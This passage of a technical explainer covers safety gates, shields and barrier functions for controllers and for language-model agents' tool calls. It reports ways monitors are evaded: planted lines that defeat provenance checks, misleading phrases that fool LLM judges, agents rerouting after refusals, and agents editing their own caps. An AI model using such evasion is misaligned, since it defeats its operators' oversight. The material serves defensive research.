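A state is then safe if the manoeuvre, started immediately, would never violate the requirement. For the car, ρ is the distance to the wall and the manoeuvre is full braking. The distance is smallest when the car has stopped, where it equals d − v²/10. The general recipe thus gives the same barrier as the stopping-distance formula.

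This barrier removes the main difficulty with limited actuators. The backup controller uses only commands that the machine can carry out, and in a safe state its command always satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter has at least one solution. The AI may choose any other command that satisfies the condition, and the machine may never perform the backup manoeuvre.

A computer cannot simulate the manoeuvre forever. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains how to simulate it for a limited time while the machine is running. In the usual form of the method, the simulated run must stay safe and end in a *backup set*, where the backup controller is known to keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup set could contain the states in which it has stopped before the wall. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds. If the simulation covers only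 3 seconds, the car is still moving at 5 m/s at the end, so the method would not count its starting state as safe even if the wall were a kilometre away.

The safe set also depends on the choice of backup manoeuvre. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from a parked truck, cannot brake in time to avoid a collision but might be able to swerve. A barrier derived from braking alone would exclude this state. Chen and colleagues found that, in many practical problems, a good backup controller gives a safe set close to the largest possible one. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup controllers, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during operation by reusing earlier simulated manoeuvres.

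These methods require much more computation than a formula such as d − v²/10, because at every update the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how small changes in the current state would alter its outcome. According to *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), doing this with a full model of the drone takes more computing power than a small racing drone can carry. The researchers still used control barrier functions to keep such a drone inside an invisible box, using only its own sensors and computer, while a human pilot flew it freely within the box at about 100 km/h.

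## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software treats some of that text as *tool calls*, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". The software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A gate fits between the request and the function and, like the spending gate, can usually just refuse the request.

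The gate receives the tool's name and the call's arguments. Depending on the design, it may also have a record of earlier calls and their results, and permission to query the database. It doesn't need access to the model's reasoning.

Many tools check only that a request is well formed. In τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the airline's cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even one that the airline's written policy forbids the agent to cancel. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran the small model gpt-4o-mini on these tasks. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have found nothing wrong.

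Telling a model the rules reduces violations but does not eliminate them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy to the prompt reduced the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 per cent. With the policy included, the rate ranged from 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson listed three requirements for a *reference monitor*, the component that decides which program may use which part of a computer. Every access must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The same requirements apply to a gate on tool calls.

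The first demand is easy to meet for an agent with a fixed list of tools, because the software that runs the tools can consult the gate on every call. An agent that may run arbitrary programs is much harder to contain. A gate on the email tool achieves little if the agent can write a script that contacts a mail server directly. The designer must also decide what happens to a call when the gate crashes. Reddy's team let the call through, so that a bug in a gate never blocks legitimate work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) block it in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, and only blocking it satisfies Anderson's first demand.

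To meet the second demand, the gate has to run outside the model's context and any files the agent can change, which takes extra care when agents edit their own code. The third demand rules out a language model as the gate, since nobody can verify one. A spending cap takes only a few lines of code, but even a short rule may depend on a large trusted base, including the software that interprets the rule and the operating system.

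### Rules about calls and their order

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent calls the refund tool (the trigger) with an amount above $500 (the condition), the rule might reject the call (the response).

Other policies concern the sequence of calls. A shop may require its agent to identify customers before discussing their orders. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. Their rule for retrieving an order allows the call only if the agent has already called the tool that finds a customer by email, that call succeeded, and the customer it returned owns the order. The record of earlier calls may not include the order's owner, so the tools' developers supply read-only functions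 that look it up.

Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. An automatic solver determines whether the formulas can all be true together. If they can, some continuation of the run still complies, and Agent-C allows the call. If they cannot, the call would complete a bad prefix.
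4. After a rejection, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model it can go back to an earlier point in the text, while a closed model has to start its answer again.

If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, provided no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The language can also express duties, such as closing every file that the agent opens. Agent-C cannot make the model fulfil a duty, so it ends the run with an error if one is still outstanding. The theorem about complete runs covers only those that end without an error.

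The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table gives results for the open model Qwen3-32B. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy.

| Guard | Retail runs with a violation | Retail success | Airline runs with a violation | Airline success |
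| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3% | 25.5% | 64.7% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 22.9% | 9.6% | 30.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 15.9% | 37.4% | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% | 0% | 35.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, still broke a rule in 7 per cent of retail runs and 30 per cent of airline runs without a guard. Agent-C reduced both figures to zero and raised the success rate from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent in retail tasks and from 42.0 to 43.5 per cent in airline tasks. In 17 further retail scenarios, a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids. Agent-C reduced the share of these runs in which the model carried out the harmful request from 29 per cent to zero.

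"No violations" means that no run broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues formalized them. They also rewrote the policy in AgentSpec's language for the comparison, so AgentSpec's violations reflect both their rewriting and the language's limits. Among other things, their AgentSpec rules failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

A gate that examines one call at a time may let an agent reach a dead end. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on their results. A program then verifies that, on every path through the flowchart, each call meets its tool's requirements, the plan can't get stuck, and the path complies with the policy.

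In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The model's plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also forbids cancelling once any of the flights has been flown, but the plan doesn't check for this. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the missing check, and the model tries again, up to eight times. More plans passed when the model had reusable sub-plans for standard procedures: 65 of 68, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

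The agent may still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass verification, so Soteria also has a gate that checks each tool call against the same rules. When the gate blocks a call, the rest of the flowchart gives the agent a way to continue.

Planning ahead also helps with duties that a gate cannot enforce. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier can reject any plan that ends successfully without this step.

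He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations with Soteria. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks.

| Benchmark | Unguarded runs with a violation | Unguarded success | Best success with another guard | Success with Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
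| τ²-bench airline | 18.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-bench retail | 12.3% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 44.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The gate, rather than the plans, prevents the violations. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the verified plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Some of the rise in success may come from extra computation, since an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without any guard. As with Agent-C, "no violations" refers to a particular list of formulas, between 24 and 41 for each benchmark. He and colleagues corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final list partly reflects the runs it was used to judge.

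### Checking what a command does

A coding agent often has one tool that can run any command on a computer, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers, and then leaks the list by running the same upload command again.

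Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a local relay. It records the requests that the command makes to the operating system and infers a list of simpler actions from them, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file". Every file has a label, and copying a file copies its label too, so a copy of a confidential file is also confidential. If the rules permit all the actions, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

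Like an edit automaton, Tether holds back changes to files until it has checked them. But if a command needs a reply from the network, Tether has to allow or block the request before the command can continue.

The rules are written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs, so the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs use. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven invariants of their 24-rule policy hold for traces of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network. The proofs concern the simplified actions and do not show that Tether infers those actions correctly. For that, the researchers relied on randomized tests and on an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts against an early version, and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it found.

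Tether was evaluated on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which coding agents did ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. The baseline was Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 0 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 29 of 344 (8.4%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
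| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 37 of 344 (10.8%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. It excludes runs with database queries, for instance, which Tether can block altogether but cannot yet analyse. Sistla and colleagues add that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether code in a file that the agent may edit is malicious. They also refined the policy on the benchmarks' own runs, so it might block more harmless work elsewhere. Because they replayed recordings, they did not measure task success.

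Tether also raises false alarms because it is conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands, such as a search through every file on the machine, that opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents.

Tether's trusted base is much larger than its rules, because it also includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, the relay, the code that infers actions, and Lean itself. The rules can meet Anderson's third demand, but the whole monitor hardly can.

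### From written policy to formal rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas and then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark.

Leaving the whole job to a model is riskier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Kamath and colleagues were more successful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules for the retail policy, and a small agent achieved exactly the same results with these as with the handwritten ones. This is a weaker test than comparing meanings, because it reveals a mistake in a rule only if the mistake affects one of the tasks.

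Translators may also leave rules out. Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera examined an earlier study of an assistant for medical records. The assistant's written policy had 88 rules, but only 23 were turned into code. The study reported no violations, which was correct for those 23 rules. Mondl's team had a language model translate the whole policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the translation for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply, and another model judged whether it matched the original text. The team then replayed the recorded runs that had passed the 23 coded rules. The new rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs, including 85 of the 86 that tried to change a record.

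Mondl and colleagues conclude that the new rules cover more of the policy, which is probably true. However, the study did not measure task success, and an assistant that can almost never update a record is of little use to a hospital. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing anything. If the benchmark gave the agent no chance to do this, a faithful translation of the policy into rules would block nearly every write.

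A correct rule can also fail because the gate lacks the information the rule depends on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Their rules required approval before risky actions such as payments. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. They flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where the agent is supposed to make payments, they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

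More detailed rules can check where a payee's account number came from, but an attacker may be able to influence the record of its origin too. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in at least 94 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by accepting a value only if it came from the specific lookup that should have produced it.

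### When a rule needs judgement

Some conditions cannot be translated, such as whether an email contains personal data. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules classified only 48.1 per cent of cases correctly on a test set dominated by attacks that depend on meaning, while four language models used as judges reached 83.6 to 85.2 per cent. But judges still make mistakes even when they are given the policy. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three models that had not been trained for the task, including GPT-6-luna, let 10.5 to 16.6 per cent of attacks succeed.

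Ray treats such a judge as a program that gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks. For a fixed source of proposals and fixed information about them, a classical theorem of statistics gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any gate can achieve at a given miss rate. Combining several judges cannot beat this limit if they all use the same information.

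Better information can improve the limit if the judge is able to use it. Ray constructed 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in untrusted text returned by a tool. Without the context, no judge could do better than chance. With the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the pairs correctly 96.7 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, but a model with 3 billion did so only 56.1 per cent of the time.

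To choose the threshold, a designer can collect n examples of violations and have the judge score them. Suppose a run has H steps and the probability of letting a violation through during the whole run should be at most δ. The designer computes

k = ⌊(n + 1) · δ/H⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and uses the k-th lowest of the n scores as the threshold. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything. Ray shows that the gate then meets the target on average over possible sets of examples, however good or bad the judge is. The guarantee assumes that violations in use resemble the examples, in the sense that nobody could tell from the scores which violations came from which group. An attacker who rewords a request to look harmless breaks this assumption.

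The method needs many examples. With a target of 5 per cent, k reaches 1 for a single step only when n is at least 19. For a run of 20 steps, n must be at least 399.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo. The requests were written instructions rather than actual tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the judges would perform with an agent's full history. The probability that a judge scored a random malicious request above a random ordinary one ranged from 66 to 86 per cent, and larger models were not consistently better. Calibration used half of the malicious requests at a time, or about 17. That was too few for a target miss rate of 5 per cent, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a target of 10 per cent, a gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the malicious requests but also blocked 78 per cent of the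 ordinary ones.

He also added a short, misleading phrase to the malicious requests without changing what they asked for. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges he tested by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Even a very good judge is unreliable over a long run. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of violations and an agent proposes 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

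1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If one proposal in ten is a violation, the probability that at least one violation gets through in 100 proposals is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. This formula assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are in practice. An agent that repeats one rejected proposal may receive the same answer every time, while one that keeps rewording its proposal may find a weakness much sooner than the formula would imply.

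### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

A judge's error rate applies only to a particular mixture of proposals, and blocking changes that mixture. The proof of the spending cap covers every possible proposal.

Ray demonstrates the problem with two imaginary systems. Without a gate, they behave identically, and the judge makes the same errors on both. But when the gate blocks the first action, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish the two systems, so such data cannot predict how well the gate will work.

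He then ran a small agent on AgentDojo with gates in place, for 949 runs in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In a separate set of 389 matched runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five other attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray attributes the new attacks to agents that changed course after a refusal. The model's behaviour also varied a little between repetitions, so chance may account for some of them.

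The same problem limits what the replays of Tether, Cedar and the approval rules can establish. A designer can see from a recording that a gate would have blocked the tenth call, but the rest of the recording shows only what happened after that call went through.

### Why gates sometimes raise task success

The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a "verifier tax" but notes that the finding rests on a single study. In that study, which used τ-bench, a gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

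Other researchers have found the opposite. Reddy and colleagues added four simple gates to the airline tasks, and gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Almost all the gain came from the gate that checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but they did not repeat that test.

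Much of this is due to the benchmark's scoring, which is based on the final state of the database. One forbidden cancellation fails the task, but if a gate blocks it, the agent still has a chance to finish correctly. The gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already block forbidden changes.

He and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. When they added the gate to Gemini's verified plans, success rose from 38 to 62 per cent because every completed task now complied with the rules. The share of tasks completed, whether or not the agent broke a rule, stayed at 62 per cent.

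By the looser measure, enforcement often reduces the share of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 per cent of the retail tasks without a guard, and between 35.1 and 44.7 per cent with the three guards that He and colleagues compared with Soteria. Soteria reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks that Opus completed from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent, but Opus completed more of them without a violation, and an operator who cares about the rules would accept that trade-off.

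Blocking harmless actions has no such offsetting benefit. In Ray's office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

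## Keeping the guarantee while the system learns

The language models in those tests had fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But many agents keep learning while in use, and a reinforcement learner changes its policy thousands of times before anyone relies on it. A test of last month's version may therefore be weak evidence about today's. Whether a proof still holds after such changes depends on whether it is about a gate outside the learner or the learner's own network.

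### Why training cannot break an external gate

Let θ stand for the learner's weights and π_θ(s) for the action it proposes in state s. Let G(s, a) be the action that the gate lets through when the proposal is a. Suppose someone has proved that

∀s ∈ I, ∀a, ∀s′ ∈ T(s, G(s, a)): s′ ∈ I

A run now alternates between acting and learning. When the agent acts, it proposes π_θ(s), which is one of the values of a that the formula covers, so the next state is in I. When the agent learns, θ changes but s does not, so the state is still in I. By induction, every state in the run is in I, however many updates there are and whatever they do to the policy. The formula does not contain θ, so the proof does not need repeating after an update. It also holds from the start of training, when the policy may be close to random.

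The argument assumes that a learning step changes θ and nothing else the proof depends on. A coding agent that can edit the file containing its spending cap violates this assumption. A shared vision network can violate it without anyone noticing. If the policy and the gate both get their distances from that network, and training adjusts it to earn more reward, an update may make obstacles appear further away than they are. The gate then receives wrong distances even though its code is unchanged. A car also keeps moving while its computer calculates an update, so if learning delays the gate's next check, the model of what can happen between checks no longer fits. The learner must therefore be unable to change the gate, its sensors or the assumptions in its model.

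The argument also holds only if the gate actually changes actions. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) calls rewards and penalties soft constraints because they only steer the learner towards a policy that eventually complies.

### Proofs about one trained network

Engineers may instead want to prove that the network itself never chooses a forbidden action. They specify a region P of inputs and a set Q of bad outputs, and a verifier determines whether any input in P produces an output in Q. For a robot, P could contain all sensor readings that indicate an obstacle close on the left, and Q the command "turn left". For common types of network this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

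A faster but less precise method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y are both between 0 and 1. Then 2x − y is between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output is between 0 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every possible output. If that range includes no bad output, the network is safe for every input in the region.

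The method is sound but not complete, because it ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals only show that it is between −1 and 1. Such overestimates tend to grow with every layer. Dividing the region into smaller ones tightens the ranges but takes more computation.

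In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared such proofs with tests. They trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world, then selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one the verifier found inputs that would lead it to choose an unsafe action. No policy they analysed was safe on every input. The networks were small, and Corsi and colleagues consider it unclear how anyone could verify a large language model this way.

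A proof covers only the weights that the verifier examined. One more training step produces a different network, which needs a new proof.

### Using verification to decide where a shield must run

Verification can still be useful when a network is safe on most inputs but not all. A shield that checks every decision can be slow. In Corsi and colleagues' tests, an episode with the full shield took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as one without, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. They therefore restricted it to the inputs where the policy might need it:

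1. A program divides the input space into regions and uses random samples to estimate which ones are safe.
2. An exact verifier called Marabou checks every region that appears safe. If it finds a bad input, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This may add some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
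4. In use, the shield runs only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

The shield was then active for 29 to 45 per cent of the decisions, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as much computing time as without a shield. Exact verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. In a second task, in which a robot finds its way without a map, the researchers skipped exact verification to save time, so those results are based on the random samples and are only probabilistic.

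Unlike the full shield's guarantee, this method's guarantee depends on the network's training. After an update, the network might choose a dangerous action in a region where the shield is switched off. A system that continues to learn must therefore run the shield everywhere or repeat the verification after each update.

### Neural networks as barriers

A neural network can also serve as the barrier function h, but training it to satisfy the barrier condition on many examples does not prove that the condition holds between them. One remedy is to use a solver to search for a state that violates the condition, add that state to the training data, and repeat.

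Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, build the proof into the search for the barrier. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined at their edges. Instead of training a network and verifying it afterwards, they divide the state space into triangles and directly choose the value of h at each corner. At every corner they have a record of at least one command and the state x′ that followed it. In terms of an h that is non-negative in the safe set, they require at each corner x that some recorded command satisfies

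h(x′) > k·h(x) + b·L·c

Here k is zero or positive and may differ between triangles, b is a limit on the slope of h, and c is the triangle's width, which includes how much the commands at its corners differ. L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how far apart the next states can be per unit of difference in the current states and commands. Two points in the triangle lead to next states at most L·c apart, so h differs by at most b·L·c between them. If the corners satisfy the condition with this margin, every point inside has a command for which h(x′) ≥ k·h(x), so the machine can always move from a safe state to another safe state.

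If b is 1, L is 1.5 and the triangles are 0.1 wide, the corners need a margin of 0.15. Halving the width halves the margin, but it takes about four times as many triangles in two dimensions and about 64 times as many of the corresponding shapes in six. Strong and colleagues demonstrate the method on two-dimensional systems and assume that L is known. If engineers estimate L from data and the estimate is too low, the proof does not hold.

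A verified barrier depends on how the machine moves, not on the policy, so a filter based on it works throughout the policy's training, provided nobody changes the barrier. If the barrier network itself continues to learn, it needs a new proof each time it changes.

### Proving a whole region of weights safe

Engineers can avoid a new proof after every update by proving in advance that many different networks are safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) searches for the largest connected region of weights in which every network meets a given requirement. Training may use any data and any algorithm, as long as a final step moves the weights back into the region. The proof covers every set of weights in the region, much as a gate's proof covers every action.

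*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The method lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe. The network gives each action a probability, and in use the agent takes the most probable one. If m actions are safe in a state, the agent will take one of them whenever their probabilities add up to more than m/(m + 1). If an unsafe action were the most probable, with probability p, the safe actions' total probability would be at most m·p and also at most 1 − p, so it could not exceed m/(m + 1). The method uses interval bounds to calculate how far each weight can move without violating this condition in any listed state. After every training step, the program resets any weight outside its permitted range to the nearest value within it.

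In one test, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake, represented by a 4 × 4 grid, without falling into the holes. It then learned to cross a second lake with the holes in different places. After ordinary training on the second lake, only 10 per cent of its crossings of the first were still safe. A common method that penalizes changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100 per cent. The agent learned the second lake perfectly with all three methods.

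The guarantee covers only the first lake, so the agent could still fall into a hole in the second. A good policy for the new task might also lie outside the permitted region. The method has to list every dangerous state, which is practical on these grids but not for a robot with a camera. On an 8 × 8 grid, the agent already did slightly worse on the new task.

For larger networks, proving how much the weights have changed is easier than proving what the change does. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a proof covering 73 blocks of weights takes 10.5 milliseconds to check. A small change in the weights limits how much the output can change, but that limit may be too loose to rule out any particular action.

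### When the gate itself is learned

The gates described so far come from a known model or a verified barrier. *ProSh* uses neither. Its shield uses a *critic*, a network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. As in the budget method for probabilistic shields, the agent has a cost budget. Whenever the agent's plan would exceed that budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

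The critic's errors then become part of the guarantee. Let Δ be its largest error for any state and action, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. An error of Δ at every future step adds up to

γΔ + γ²Δ + γ³Δ + … = γΔ/(1 − γ)

With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent may exceed its budget by up to 0.99, or 99 times the error. ProSh uses this formula when discussing how the excess disappears as the critic improves. Its main theorem gives a larger bound, 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in this example. The bound is larger because errors can enter twice at each step, through the estimate for the chosen action and the estimate for the next state.

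The experiments used γ = 0.995 and budgets of 5 or 10, with a cost of 1 for each step in which the agent broke a rule. The theorem allows an excess of 4 if the critic's error is 0.01. If the error is 0.5, it allows an excess of 200, which is the total cost of breaking a rule at every step. The critic must therefore be very accurate for the theorem to give a useful limit. Its accuracy is hard to check because Δ is the largest error over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

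ProSh did much better than the bound requires. It stayed within budget throughout training in two simulated running tasks, and after the first few steps in two tasks where a robot had to drive in circles. But the budget limits only the average cost across runs. In ProSh's example, the budget is 0.5 and the optimal policy incurs a cost of 1 in half of all runs. Such a guarantee is too weak for a prohibition that must hold in every run, even if the critic is perfect.

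### What a policy learns behind a gate

An external gate keeps the system safe during training, but it does not necessarily teach the policy to be safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that the agent learns in a protected environment and may come to depend on the filter. Operators might still want to remove the filter to reduce computation and communication. For a team of 20 robots, a filter that coordinated all their movements took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the available time, and needed information from every robot.

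In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross an arena with a barrier filter that prevented every collision, then switched the filter off. Without it, three robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes with four obstacles present. All of them still reached their goals, so an operator who measured only task success would have missed the collisions.

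They give two reasons. First, as with post-shields, the algorithm may credit a dangerous proposal with the result of the corrected action. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

To address the first problem, they trained the policy only on actions the filter had let through. To address the second, they generated artificial near-collisions, calculated what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to do the same. The table shows how often episodes included a collision after they removed the filter.

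| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Imitating the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions and imitation | 0% | 7.0% |

None of these policies had trained with 16 robots. Across all the training settings, the policies that combined both methods and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. That is strong evidence of safety in those settings, but it is consistent with a collision rate of roughly one in 600 episodes.

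Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how unsafe such a policy can be. Suppose the filter required ḣ ≥ −αh, and the policy without the filter misses this by at most ν, so that ḣ ≥ −αh − ν. When h has fallen to −ν/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further. If the filter kept a safety margin ρ, the robots cannot collide as long as ν is less than αρ. But this guarantee requires knowing ν for every state the robots will reach, and more training can change ν. The simple form of the result also applies only to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, like those in the table, the researchers relied on tests.

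Keeping the gate is simpler when there is enough time to run it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same ideal filter performs as well in the long run as one trained with the safety constraints directly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains the policy to choose strategies that the filter rarely has to correct, and describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical.

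Anisimov and colleagues note that a permanent gate, or shield, keeps a system safe after unrestricted retraining but may hide that the policy no longer behaves safely without it. Operators can watch for this by recording how often the gate intervenes. They also need to measure harms that the gate does not check for. In *ShieldNN* (2020), driving agents trained with a filter against hitting obstacles hit the curb more often than those trained without it.

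## Keeping the guarantee when the world differs from the model

The proof of an external gate holds for whatever policy training produces, but it relies on a model of how the world responds to each action, so a change in the world can break it. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested under and those it is used in. It includes four changes that affect a guarantee differently. One concerns a *predicate*, a condition that a rule tests, such as "this street is closed to cars".

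| Change | Example for a car | Proof that covers every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A traffic situation that the AI never met in training | Still holds |
| Different dynamics | A wet road weakens the brakes | Can fail |
| Wrong measurements | Dirt on a sensor makes a wall appear further away | Can fail |
| A predicate whose meaning has moved | The city closes another street, and the gate's map does not include it | Can fail |

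The proof still holds when the AI reacts strangely to an unfamiliar input, because the AI can only choose an action and the proof covers every action. The other three changes make the formula stop matching the world. A statistical guarantee, such as an error rate measured in tests, can fail under any of the four changes, because it applies only to situations like those in the tests.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put obstacles on its learned path. Without a shield, the agent followed its old path and collided. With a shield that replaced every dangerous move with "stop", it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Their own shield simulates future moves to choose among the safe actions, and looking one step further ahead was enough for the agent to find a way round. Both shields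 prevented collisions because their safety model included the new obstacles. If a camera had missed one, either shield could have allowed a crash.

### The braking car on a wet road

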